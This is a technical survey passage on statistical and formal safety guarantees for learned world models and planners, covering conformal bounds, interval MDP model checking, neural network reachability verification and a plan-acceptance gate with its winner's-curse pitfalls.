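Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, try to get a bound for the next step in places the model has never seen. Their planner builds safety tubes as SLS² does, but it works with physical states instead of images. A network predicts the shape of the error ellipsoid for each state and action. To set its size, the planner weights every calibration case by its distance $d_i$ from the planned state and action:

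$$w_i = \rho^{\,d_i},$$

with $\rho$ slightly below 1, so nearby cases count more. These weights do not estimate how often a policy visits a place. They express the assumption that nearby errors are more informative. During operation, the planner adds each newly observed error to the calibration set.

The guarantee loses coverage to the extent that errors at the planned state differ from errors in the calibration data. To bound the loss, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the total variation between the error distributions at two places is at most a constant $c$ times their distance. The loss at each step is then at most

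$$2c \sum_i \widetilde{w}_i\, d_i,$$

where the $\widetilde{w}_i$ are the weights divided by their total, including the weight of the new case. A further term covers the width of the tube, because the robot may end up beside the planned state.

The bound therefore extends beyond the data only as far as the errors change gradually, and the permitted rate is very low. If the calibration data lie about 3 units away, the loss can reach $6c$ per step, or $90c$ over a 15-step plan. Keeping the total below 10 percentage points requires $c$ to be at most about 0.001. Nobody can check whether $c$ is that small from the existing data, because they don't cover the region in question.

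Total variation also makes the assumption hard to satisfy. The paper treats the true dynamics as deterministic, so a fixed model's error at a given state and action is a single number. If two error distributions each put all their probability on a different number, the total variation between them is 1, however close the numbers are, as with the robot that stopped at 2.00 metres instead of 2.01. On this reading, the assumption fails wherever the error varies, unless noise spreads the error over a range of values.

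The distance weights alone widen the margin little near the data. For most of the car experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues used $\rho = 0.97$, 10,000 calibration cases and a miss rate of 0.67% per step. If all the cases were equally far away, the margin would become infinite only at a distance of about 138 units, while the car's test area measured 5 by 10 metres. Inside such an area, any widening must come mainly from the network that predicts the ellipsoid's shape, which is extrapolating there, and from errors observed along the way.

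In one experiment, a simulated car's start and goal were both in a region without training data, where an added force steered it towards an obstacle. The force switched on at the region's boundary, so the errors changed abruptly there. Early in the run, the real errors fell outside the predicted ellipsoids and the bound failed, though the car still reached its goal reliably. The errors returned inside the ellipsoids once the planner had collected enough observations. This happened sooner when the original calibration set was small, because each new observation then had more influence.

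In a harder test with added friction and slipping, the planner succeeded in all ten runs. A variant with a ball-shaped error bound of the same form everywhere succeeded in nine, and a planner without error bounds succeeded in eight. A simulated quadcopter completed eight of ten flights past an obstacle with error bounds and four of ten without them. With ten runs each, chance could explain these differences.

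As with SLS², the miss probabilities add up over a run. Even if the shift doesn't reduce coverage, a miss probability of 0.67% per step adds up to 100% after 150 steps.

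## How can a verifier use a learned model and its error bounds?

Most of the error bounds in the previous sections come from one formula for a whole run. A verifier analyses the model itself, so it can use a separate error bound at every state and count each error only to the extent that it could change the answer. Some verifiers divide the states into finitely many cells and compute probabilities for them. Others analyse a neural network directly by propagating sets of inputs through its layers.

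### Model checking with uncertain probabilities

A *probabilistic model checker* computes the probability that a run of a finite model meets its specification. Engineers usually write the specification in temporal logic, which has operators such as $\mathcal{G}$ for "always" and $\mathcal{F}$ for "eventually". The warehouse robot's task becomes

$$\mathcal{G}\,\neg\text{collision} \;\wedge\; \mathcal{F}\,\text{delivered}.$$

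The checker uses value iteration, as in the verification of WAE-MDP's latent model, but without discounting, and it assigns 1 to a delivery and 0 to a collision. If a task has several stages, such as fetching a parcel before delivering it, the checker adds the completed stages to the state.

The result is exact for the model, but it gives no sign of how much it would change if the transition probabilities were slightly wrong. An *interval Markov decision process* replaces each transition probability with a range, and the checker computes with the worst values in the ranges. Suppose a model gives a robot a 2% chance of collision at each step, and the true chance may be one percentage point higher or lower. Over ten steps, the chance of a collision is

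$$1 - 0.98^{10} = 18.3\% \quad\text{in the model, and}\quad 1 - 0.97^{10} = 26.3\% \quad\text{at worst.}$$

The checker reports 26.3% as the guaranteed limit.

With several actions and next states, the calculation becomes

$$p_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \min_{\mu \in \Gamma(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, p_k(s'),$$

where $p_k(s)$ is the guaranteed probability of success within $k$ steps and $\Gamma(s,a)$ contains every distribution that fits the ranges. The maximum selects the agent's action. The minimum represents an imaginary adversary who picks the worst permitted distribution. A *robust* Markov decision process is the general version, in which $\Gamma$ can be any set of distributions.

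For ranges, the worst distribution is easy to find. In this example, the robot is about to leave a junction.

| Next state | Permitted range | Chance of success from there | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 60–80% | 100% | 60% |
| Waiting bay | 15–35% | 90% | 35% |
| Collision | 1–5% | 0% | 5% |

The lower limits add up to 76%. The adversary assigns the remaining 24% to the worst states first. It gives 4 points to the collision, which brings it to its upper limit, and the other 20 to the waiting bay. The guaranteed probability of success is $0.6 + 0.35 \times 0.9 = 91.5\%$.

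This method weights each error by its effect on the result, which the bounds for WAE-MDP did not do. An error about the ceiling lamp, for example, gets no weight. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, make the same point about finite models in general: building the abstraction error into the model gives more accurate guarantees than the conservative ones obtained by computing the error separately and adding it to the result.

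A reliability score could supply the ranges. If the total variation distance between the real and predicted transitions is at most $\varepsilon$ at some state and action, each probability there is off by at most $\varepsilon$. The corridor would then get narrow ranges and the shortcut wide ones, and a policy that stays in the corridor would keep a strong guarantee. But the bound has to hold at each state, and an average such as the local loss doesn't ensure that.

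*Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) also lets the adversary choose a different probability within the range each time the same state and action recur. Suppose a conveyor sends each parcel left with an unknown probability between 40% and 60%, and a task succeeds if the first parcel goes left and the second goes right. If the probability is fixed, the chance of success is at least $0.4 \times 0.6 = 24\%$. If it may change between parcels, the guarantee drops to $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$. The extra caution makes sense because a cell contains many states, and the robot may enter it at a different point each time.

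### Getting the ranges from a network or from data

In *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) build an interval model from a neural network that predicts the next physical state, with Gaussian noise added to the prediction. They divide the state space into cells. For each action and each pair of cells, they need the lowest and highest probability of moving from a state in the first cell to the second cell.

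The verifier first computes a box that contains every prediction the network makes for states in the starting cell. The probability of landing in the target cell is lowest if the prediction is at the corner of the box farthest from the target's centre, and highest if it is at the nearest point. For example, suppose the network predicts stopping points between 2.0 and 2.2 metres for a cell, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the target cell runs from 2.1 to 2.3 metres. If the noise is Gaussian, the probability of landing in the target cell is between about 16% (for a prediction of 2.0 metres) and 68% (for 2.2 metres).

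| Starting cell | Predicted stopping points | Probability of landing in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cell | 2.0–2.2 m | 16–68% |
| One half | 2.0–2.1 m | 16–48% |
| Other half | 2.1–2.2 m | 48–68% |

Smaller cells give narrower ranges, but halving every cell along each of five variables multiplies their number by 32. Adams and colleagues start with a coarse grid and split only the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty. For a car that has to pass an obstacle, this took about a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid would have. Their experiments ran on a laptop processor.

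| State variables | Network layers and units per layer | Final number of cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 20 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| 3 (the car) | 4 × 50 | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| 5 | 5 × 100 | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

The guarantee applies to the network and its assumed noise. If the real car behaves differently from the network, the computed probabilities may be wrong. To extend the guarantee to the real car, an engineer would have to widen every range by an upper bound on the network's error.

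Ranges can also come from data. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) computes them from samples of the noise, without assuming a form for its distribution. As a rough guide to how much data this takes, if 20 of 1,000 observed crossings end in a collision, the true rate is between about 1.2% and 3.1% at 95% confidence, which is close to the range in the ten-step example.

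A proof needs all the ranges to be right at once. A million ranges will all hold with at least 99% confidence if each fails with probability at most one in a hundred million. By Hoeffding's inequality, such a range is only about 2.3 times as wide as a single 95% range from the same number of samples. The method in the 2023 paper remained practical with hundreds of millions of transitions.

### Why ranges can be too loose

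Giving each cell its own probability range loses information about how the cells are related. In an example by Gracia and Lahijanian, a random disturbance falls into one of five equally likely intervals. Any disturbance in one of these intervals moves the system into cell 5 or cell 6, but the verifier cannot determine which, so each cell gets a lower limit of 0. The adversary may then assign both cells zero probability, even though their combined probability must be at least 20%.

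Their alternative, a *set-valued* Markov decision process, fixes the probability of each disturbance interval $c$ and lets the adversary choose only among the cells $q_c$ that it can lead to:

$$\min_{\mu}\sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,p_k(s') = \sum_{c} \Pr(c)\,\min_{s' \in q_c} p_k(s').$$

Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same division into cells and disturbance intervals, this method always gives guarantees at least as strong as ranges do. In their experiments, which had two to four state variables, it was up to ten times as fast as the interval method with few variables and a coarse division of the disturbance, but slower with more variables or a finer division.

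A conformal prediction set $C(s,a)$ with coverage $1-\alpha$ would fit this form if the checker treated every miss as a failure:

$$p_{k+1}(s) = \max_a\,(1-\alpha)\min_{s' \in C(s,a)} p_k(s').$$

But the calculation requires this coverage at every state, and Vovk proved that no useful guarantee of this kind is possible in a continuous space. An engineer could calibrate each cell separately. A prediction set of finite size with 99% coverage then needs 99 recorded transitions per action from each cell, or about 1.5 million for 15,000 cells and a single action. The coverage would still be an average over the states within each cell.

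The number of cells is the main limit on all these methods. With ten divisions per variable, five variables give 100,000 cells. The smallest latent state in the constrained SLS² tasks has 10 dimensions, which would give 10 billion cells. Finite models therefore suit systems with few variables, or encoders that produce a small set of codes.

### Pushing a set through a neural network

A neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so a verifier can bound its outputs without dividing all its internal values into cells. For example, suppose a small network has one input, $x$, between −1 and 1. Its two hidden units compute $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, and its output is their sum. This sum equals $|x|$, so the output lies between 0 and 1.

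*Interval propagation* computes a range for each unit in turn. Both hidden units range from 0 to 1, so the computed output range is 0 to 2. This range is valid, but its upper limit is twice as high as necessary because the calculation treats the two units as independent, although they can never both be positive.

*Linear relaxation* keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Between −1 and 1,

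$$\max(0,x) \le \frac{1+x}{2}, \qquad \max(0,-x) \le \frac{1-x}{2}.$$

When the verifier adds the two limits, $x$ cancels, which leaves the correct upper limit of 1.

In larger networks the errors rarely cancel this neatly. The straight line $(1+x)/2$ is 0.5 at $x=0$, where the unit's actual output is 0, and later layers can magnify this gap. The gap arises only when a unit's input can be either positive or negative. If the verifier splits the input range at 0, both units are exactly linear on each half, and even interval propagation gives the right answer. *Branch and bound* repeats such splits until it proves the property for every piece or finds a counterexample. If $n$ units could still have inputs of either sign, there are up to $2^n$ combinations to check.

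### Following a controller through time

A controller's action changes the state, which changes the next observation and the next action. To verify this loop, a program starts with a set of states, bounds the actions the controller could take in them, and computes a set that contains every possible next state. Repeating this gives a reachable set for each step. If none of these sets contains a collision, no run from the starting set can end in one.

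Treating related quantities as independent loosens the bounds more here than in a single network. Suppose a robot's deviation from its path, $x$, is at most 1 metre, and its controller removes half the deviation at each step. The next deviation is $x - 0.5x$, which is at most half a metre. If the verifier bounds $x$ and $0.5x$ separately, it gets a limit of $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ metres. After ten steps, the computed limit is 58 metres, while the real deviation is at most 1 millimetre.

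*Symbolic* analysis reduces this error by treating several steps as one large function, which preserves the relation between state and action but makes the problem harder to solve. *Backward* analysis starts from the collision and computes a set containing every state that could lead to it. A verifier can combine backward and forward analysis by computing the robot's reachable set for part of the run, then checking that it shares no state with the backward set for the remaining time.

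When a controller uses camera images, the verifier also needs a description of which images could appear in each state. No equation provides this, so engineers train a surrogate that generates an image from the state. Earlier surrogates were mostly *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), image generators trained against a second network that is itself trained to distinguish their output from real images. A GAN also takes random numbers as input to vary its images. These numbers have no physical meaning, so a proof that covers a range of them does not correspond to any particular range of weather or lighting.

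### Verifying an emergency brake

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replace the random numbers with physical quantities in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Their world model is narrower than those in previous sections because it generates only the camera image; known equations of motion determine the next state. For a colour camera on a car, the extra input is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over this range covers every image the surrogate can produce under those conditions.

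The colour model has only 28,591 parameters and trained in about 30 seconds on 32 × 32 images from a driving simulator. Akinwande and colleagues chose layers that verifiers can bound tightly. For example, they avoided a common normalisation that divides by a quantity computed from the input, because verifiers bound such divisions loosely.

In the test, a car has to brake for a stationary obstacle. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from the image and another chooses how hard to brake. The starting distance ranges from 0 to 60 metres and the speed from 0 to 30 metres per second. A grid divides these starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. To verify a cell, the program has to prove that the car stops in time from every state in it, whatever images the surrogate produces. The proof also covers any change in the sun's altitude between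 steps, even from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second.

The procedure first runs thousands of simulations per cell to look for collisions. It then applies forward analysis, splitting, symbolic analysis and backward analysis to the remaining cells. The table compares the results with those of an earlier verifier by Cai, Fan and Bak.

| Surrogate and verifier | Proved safe | Collision found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
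|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The complete result is for the GAN that Cai and colleagues had already released, so it demonstrates the verification procedure rather than the new world model. About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours went to cells the earlier verifier had not resolved. Most of the collisions are weak evidence about the controller because, under the test's equations of motion, about 32% of the starting states lead to a collision even with full braking.

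In the colour test, the procedure has resolved 82% of the cells and has not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. In the grayscale test, the first 80% of cells took 160 GPU-hours and the last 20% took 880. Akinwande and colleagues expect the colour test to need about 3,600 GPU-hours in total if it follows the same pattern.

Backward analysis decided 58% of the cells that were proved safe in the grayscale test and 90% in the colour test. Symbolic analysis decided three cells in the grayscale test and none in the colour test, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why it helped so little.

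The type of network that reads the image also strongly affects how much computation verification takes. The colour benchmark originally used *attention* layers, which compare different parts of an image with one another. Verifiers still lack efficient ways to bound these layers, so Akinwande and colleagues used a convolutional network for the main colour result. They also tried three networks on one block of cells, with a budget of 10 GPU-hours for each network.

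| Network that estimates the distance | Parameters | Cells verified | GPU time per cell | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 minutes | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 11 minutes | 0.383 m |
| Original, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 minutes | 0.166 m |

The original network was more than twice as accurate as the other two but took about twelve times as long to verify as the convolutional one. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is faster to verify.

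All these results apply to the surrogate, and Akinwande and colleagues state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". They measure the surrogate's accuracy on held-out images with structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. Their colour world model scored 0.823, compared with 0.489 for a colour GAN with 3.86 million parameters, though the world model had the advantage of being given each image's true sun altitude. The grayscale GAN in the completed proof scored 0.449.

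Neither score gives an upper bound on how much the distance estimate could differ between a generated image and a real one. Even the comparison images came from a simulator. A smaller gap is that the bounding software uses 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that its bounds account for rounding errors.

### Adding a statistical bound to the proof

In *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) connect the surrogate to the system it represents by measuring how far the surrogate's trajectories diverge from the system's. Their world model produces one image for each state, with no extra input. They train it to match the original image and to make the controller choose the same action. The second requirement matters because a small shift in an object's position may hardly change the image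 but could change the action a lot.

To compute reachable sets, Geng and colleagues use *star sets*, which describe a set by a centre, a list of directions and linear limits on the distance along them. Linear layers transform a star set exactly, while other layers require an approximation that contains every possible output. The argument for the original system then has four steps:

1. For every starting state in a set $S_0$, the verifier proves that the surrogate's state at step $t$, written $\hat{s}_t$, lies in a reachable set $\mathcal{R}_t$.
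2. An engineer runs both systems from the same $k$ randomly chosen starts. For each pair of runs, the engineer records the largest distance between the original state $s_t$ and the surrogate's state:

$$\delta_i = \max_{0 \le t \le T} \lVert s_t^{(i)} - \hat{s}_t^{(i)} \rVert_1,$$

where the norm adds up the differences in all state variables.

3. Let $\Delta$ be the $\lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these distances. By the rank argument of conformal prediction, a new original run stays within $\Delta$ of its surrogate at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
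4. In that case, $s_t$ lies within $\Delta$ of some point in $\mathcal{R}_t$. If the final reachable set, enlarged by $\Delta$ on all sides, fits inside the goal, the original system reaches the goal with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

Suppose the verifier proves that a car in the surrogate always stops between 1.5 and 4 metres from an obstacle, and the 95% deviation bound is 1 metre. The original car then stops between 0.5 and 5 metres away with probability at least 95%. With a deviation bound of 2 metres, the enlarged interval would include a collision, so the verifier could not certify the car as safe.

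The reachable sets hold with certainty for every start in $S_0$, as long as the verification software is correct. The geometry of enlarging them also holds for every start. Only the deviation bound is statistical, and it requires new starts to come from the same distribution as the calibration starts. Like the worst-error method for rollouts, it covers the whole run at once. If the calibration runs come from a physical machine, the bound also includes errors in the equations of motion, because it compares where the two systems end up.

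The "real" system in the experiments was a simulation with its original images. Geng and colleagues tested three standard control tasks over 20 steps, and a later revision added a braking system, which the table omits. A cell counts as successful if all 100 sampled runs of the original system reached the goal. The deviation bounds have a nominal coverage of 95%.

| | CartPole | MountainCar | Pendulum |
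|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | angle within 0.209 radians | position at least 0.5 | angle within 0.15 radians |
| Deviation bound, deterministic model | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| Deviation bound, GAN | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 |
| Successful cells certified, surrogate only | 85.2% | 96.4% | 92.9% |
| Successful cells certified, with deviation bound | 13.0% | 94.1% | 64.6% |

Adding the statistical bound had little effect on MountainCar but removed most of the certificates for CartPole. Geng and colleagues attribute the drop to CartPole's sensitivity, since small errors grow quickly when the pole is close to falling. The size of the goal also matters, since a deviation of 0.093 in CartPole uses up 44% of the permitted angle on either side, compared with 33% for Pendulum. The GAN's bound alone exceeds the permitted angle, so no cell could be certified in either task.

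Training the surrogate to match the controller's actions reduced the deviation bounds by 9% to 24%. Without this training, the bound for CartPole would have been 0.111, more than half the permitted angle.

### How much the combined guarantee covers

The 95% is an average over all the starts in $S_0$, but each certificate applies to a single cell. CartPole has 3,600 cells. If starts are spread evenly over them, every run from 180 cells could exceed the deviation bound without contradicting the theorem. At most 13% of the cells, or about 470, have a certificate. If all 180 bad cells were among them, more than a third of the runs from certified cells could fail.

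In the tests, all 100 sampled runs in every certified cell reached the goal, but the theorem does not guarantee this. To guarantee 95% for each cell, an engineer could calibrate the cells separately, which would take at least 19 runs per cell, or 68,400 for CartPole.

As with WAE-MDP, an engineer could instead count outcomes directly. If 59 independent runs all reach the goal, the success rate is above 95% at 95% confidence. The combined method again has the advantage that a single deviation bound can be used to check any goal over the same 20 steps. The reachable sets also show which starting states leave enough margin for that deviation.

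Both the proof and the deviation bound apply to one controller, so an engineer who retrains it has to run the verifier again and collect new trajectories.

Geng and colleagues removed the GAN's random inputs because those inputs made the reachable sets too large. Akinwande and colleagues object that a deterministic surrogate cannot represent changes in lighting or weather. Geng and colleagues account for such changes only in the deviation bound, so a calibration set recorded at noon gives no guarantee at dusk. If the surrogate took the sun's altitude as an input, the proof could cover both noon and dusk, and a deviation bound could cover the remaining errors. Neither paper combines such a surrogate with a deviation bound, and the bound would still need calibration runs with the same mix of lighting as in operation.

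## Should the model be scored, or each decision made with it?

Most of the scores so far measure how large a model's errors are on average, in the worst case or at a given state. Zhu and colleagues instead score each comparison between a new plan and the present one. The new plan is acceptable only if its predicted advantage is larger than the possible error in that prediction, so the same model can be accurate enough for one choice but not for another.

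Errors can cancel when the model compares two plans. If the model leaves out a queue at the loading dock that takes 5 points off every route, it overrates both plans by 5 points but predicts the difference between them correctly. The bound in the first section adds the two errors and allows for an error of 10 points in the difference, while a score that measured the comparison's own error would be zero.

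### Why failures don't reveal their cause

When an agent fails, an engineer may want to know whether to improve the planner or the world model. Let $J^*$ be the best achievable value, $\widehat{\pi}$ the policy that the planner produces with the learned model, and $\pi^\circ$ the policy that the same planner would produce with a perfect model. Then

$$J^* - J(\widehat{\pi}) = \underbrace{J^* - J(\pi^\circ)}_{\text{planner's share}} + \underbrace{J(\pi^\circ) - J(\widehat{\pi})}_{\text{model's share}}.$$

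Zhu and colleagues prove that we may learn nothing about this split no matter how long we watch the agent. In a version of their example, a robot chooses one of three routes and then either delivers its parcel or doesn't. The planner compares only routes A and B, and it takes A if they look equally good.

| Route | Model's prediction | Warehouse 1 | Warehouse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | fails | fails |
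| B | fails | succeeds | fails |
| C | fails | succeeds | succeeds |

The robot takes route A and fails every time in both warehouses, so their records are identical. In warehouse 1, a perfect model would have sent it down route B, so the whole loss is due to the model. In warehouse 2, the planner would have failed even with a perfect model because it never considers route C, so the whole loss is due to the planner. If route B succeeds some of the time, the loss can be split between the two in any proportion without changing the records. Any estimate of the split based on the records can be wrong by at least half the loss, so no method has a better worst case than always assigning half to each.

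The model predicts route A, the only one the robot takes, exactly. Low error on visited states therefore doesn't rule out the model as a cause of a bad decision. The model's share of the blame can even be negative, since a wrong prediction may accidentally lead a poor planner to a good route.

Trying route B would settle the question. In 400 constructed pairs of environments, Zhu and colleagues' attribution was right 50.25% of the time without such trials and 100% with enough of them.

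*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar intervention on visual planners. It takes tasks with a known solution and scores that solution with the planner's cost function, the predicted distance from a goal image. If the solution scores better than every plan the planner tried, the search missed it. Otherwise, the cost function ranked a failing plan at least as high as a working one.

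With DINO-WM, the planner failed 20 of 64 development tasks that involved pushing a T-shaped block. In 17 of them, the planner's cost function scored the known solution better than all 900 recorded candidates, so a better search might have helped. On MetaWorld's robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better. There the cost function separated successes from failures well when applied to the real final image (0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but hardly at all when applied to the predicted one (0.54). Quadrupling the search improved real outcomes only where the search had caused the failures.

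### The gate

Zhu and colleagues' rule for accepting a plan, which they call Dual-Frontier, doesn't require knowing who was to blame for past failures. It computes a margin

$$T = S - B - \xi,$$

where $S$ is the predicted gain of the new plan over a reference plan, $B$ bounds the model's error about that gain, and $\xi$ allows for having estimated $S$ from a limited number of imagined runs.

Conformal prediction supplies $B$. The engineer collects $n$ earlier requests, each with a reference plan, a candidate and a known real gain, and records the error $e_j$ of each predicted gain. A score $u$, fitted on separate data, predicts how large the error will be. If $q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest value of $e_j - u_j$, then $B = \max(0,\, u + q)$ for a new request. For $N$ independent pairs of imagined runs with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$,

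$$\xi = H R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that this allowance is too small.

Suppose a delivery takes ten steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 1\%$ and 10,000 imagined pairs, $\xi$ is about 0.3 points. The engineer has 99 calibration requests and chooses $\alpha = 5\%$, so $q$ is the 95th smallest value, which we take to be 0.5. The reference is the robot's usual drive along the corridor.

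| Proposal | Predicted gain $S$ | Predicted error $u$ | Bound $B$ | Margin $T$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive faster in the corridor | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | Accept |
| Take the shortcut | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | −1.8 | Keep the reference and gather evidence |
| Keep to the left of the corridor | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.7 | Keep the reference |

The shortcut has the highest predicted gain, but the model may be wrong by more than that. The shortcut is worth investigating because its gain exceeds the 0.3 points of estimation error. The gain from keeping left does not, so it may come entirely from random variation between imagined runs. More imagined runs could show whether it does, without any real-world trials, but they would not reduce $B$.

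The gate can accept a plan that is no better than the reference only if $B$ or $\xi$ is too small, so the probability of this is at most $\alpha + \delta$, or 6% here. This is a share of all requests, including those the gate rejects. If the gate accepts 100 of 1,000 requests, an average of up to 60 of those 100 plans could be bad. For an acceptance rate $p$, the bound on the share of bad plans among those accepted is $(\alpha+\delta)/p$.

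### When a plan wins by luck

A planner makes this worse by choosing the plan with the highest predicted gain. Suppose every available plan is exactly as good as the reference, and each predicted gain has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 point. A two-sided 95% error bound for one plan is then 1.96 points. If we ignore $\xi$, the gate would behave as follows.

| Plans compared | Average predicted gain of the winner | Chance that the winner passes the gate | Error bound needed to cover every plan |
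|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 1.96 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 22% | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 92% | 3.48 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | almost 100% | 4.06 |

The bound is correct for each plan considered alone, but a planner that compares 100 plans will nearly always find one whose error exceeds it. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse* or the *optimizer's curse*. For $N$ plans of equal value with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overestimate of the winning plan's value grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Jia and colleagues note that an error shared by all plans doesn't affect the choice, so $\sigma$ measures only the part that differs between them. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) adds that the last candidates a planner considers tend to be nearly tied, which is when such errors decide the choice.

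Accepting or rejecting a plan is a form of selection, even when there is only one plan. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a harmful change measured with noise as large as the harm. If the change lowers performance by 1 point, its measured effect is correct on average. But the measurements that come out positive are too high by an average of 1.53 points, so among them the change appears to gain about half a point.

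A model can overrate the decision it recommends even without random noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a model's average error on randomly assigned treatments can be made as small as one likes. The model still badly overrates the treatment it recommends, because that treatment lies in a small region where its straight-line fit is wrong. More data of the same kind would not remove the error.

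The engineer can respond in several ways:

- Calibrate on plans that were chosen in the same way. Zhu and colleagues count the selection procedure as part of the request, so errors on randomly chosen plans can't calibrate the gate for the best of 100.
- Fix a pool of $m$ plans in advance and give each a miss rate of $\alpha/m$. For 100 plans, this costs as much calibration data as dividing a failure budget over 100 steps.
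- Calibrate only on cases that the same rule would have selected. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to find the calibration cases that remain exchangeable with a selected one, and *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) extends the idea to general selection rules.
- Test the winner on fresh data that played no part in choosing it.

### What the evidence costs

The engineer can test one plan directly, without a world model, by running the candidate and the reference in $n$ independent pairs of real runs. By the formula for $\xi$, with $\alpha$ in place of $\delta$, a measured gain of 1 point in the ten-step delivery is enough at 95% confidence after about 600 pairs.

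Calibrating the gate takes more real runs, because the real gain must be measured for every calibration request. Measuring one gain to within 1 point at 95% confidence takes about 740 pairs of runs, so 99 requests take about 73,000 pairs. The chance of a bad measurement also adds to the 6% risk. By this rough count, the gate saves real runs only if the agent faces more than about 120 such decisions.

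Zhu and colleagues also give a certificate that covers every comparison in one environment, including those that a planner picks after searching millions of plans. It bounds the transition probabilities themselves, so the choice of plan can't invalidate it. The engineer samples each state-action pair $n$ times. If there are $D$ states and $m$ pairs, rewards are known, and

$$n > \frac{2}{s^2}\left[D\ln 2 + \ln\frac{4m}{\alpha}\right],$$

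then the audit certifies every plan whose predicted gain exceeds the greatest possible effect of the model's true error by at least $sK$, where $K = R_{\max}H(H-1)$. With 100 states, 400 pairs, $s = 0.01$ and 95% confidence,

$$n > \frac{2}{0.0001}\,(69.3 + 10.4) \approx 1.59 \text{ million}.$$

The total is about 640 million samples. For the ten-step delivery, $K$ is 90, so the certified margin is 0.9 points. The three approaches compare as follows, with each pair of runs counted as 20 transitions.

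| Evidence | Real transitions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test | 12,000 | One comparison |
| Calibrated gate | 1.5 million | Requests like the calibration requests, on average |
| Full audit | 640 million | Every comparison in this environment |

The audit needs far more samples for longer tasks. Over 100 steps, $K$ is 9,900, so $s = 0.01$ corresponds to 99 points out of a possible 100. Certifying a margin of 1 point would take about 16 billion samples per pair. The audit also requires placing the robot in every state and trying every action there, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

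These numbers are sufficient, and a better method might need fewer trials, but any method needs some minimum. In Zhu and colleagues' simplest example, the gate has to determine whether an action's success rate is one percentage point above or below that of the reference. Doing this with at most a 5% chance of error either way takes at least 1,656 trials, and halving the difference quadruples that number.

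Reusing an audit can make up for the queries it takes when the environment is small. In a test with eight state-action pairs, one audit shared across 200 comparisons took 664 queries, while repeating the audit for each comparison took 350,400 at the same overall risk and power.

### Testing the gate

Zhu and colleagues tested the gate with language models that call software tools. The language model produces a call, a separate world model called Qwen-AgentWorld proposes a revision and predicts its consequences, and the gate accepts or rejects the revision. The table gives average success on three public benchmarks.

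| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the revision | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always use it | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Use it if the predicted gain is positive | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Full gate | 91.6% | 92.0% |

According to the paper, the gate uses the world model's repeated scores for the revision and measures of confidence, agreement and risk, without access to the correct answers for the test requests. Correct answers are used only to calibrate $B$, on a separate 20% of requests. Most of the reported improvement over the unaided model comes from requiring a positive predicted gain, and the two error terms add six or seven points.

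However, some of the results contradict the described procedure. All the rules are supposed to choose between the same two stored outputs. On one benchmark, a rule based on the world model's confidence accepted 99.5% of Llama's revisions, so its success rate should be within half a point of the rate for always accepting, but the reported rates are 35.1% and 22.5%. The other two benchmarks have gaps of 19 and 22 points, again with about 99% of revisions accepted. Until someone explains this, we can't tell from the table how much of the 91.6% is due to the gate.

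The paper also does not report $\alpha$, $\delta$ or the number of repeated scores. The scores run from −1 to 1, so with $\delta = 5\%$ a predicted gain of 0.5 would need at least 24 repeated scores to pass, even with a perfect world model.

The evidence is cleaner from small simulated environments with 16 states and four actions, where the experimenters could compute the real value of every plan. Over 11,520 requests, accepting every predicted improvement did harm in 5.1% of cases, and the gate reduced this to 0.3%. With little data, the certificate derived from the theorems sometimes rejected everything.

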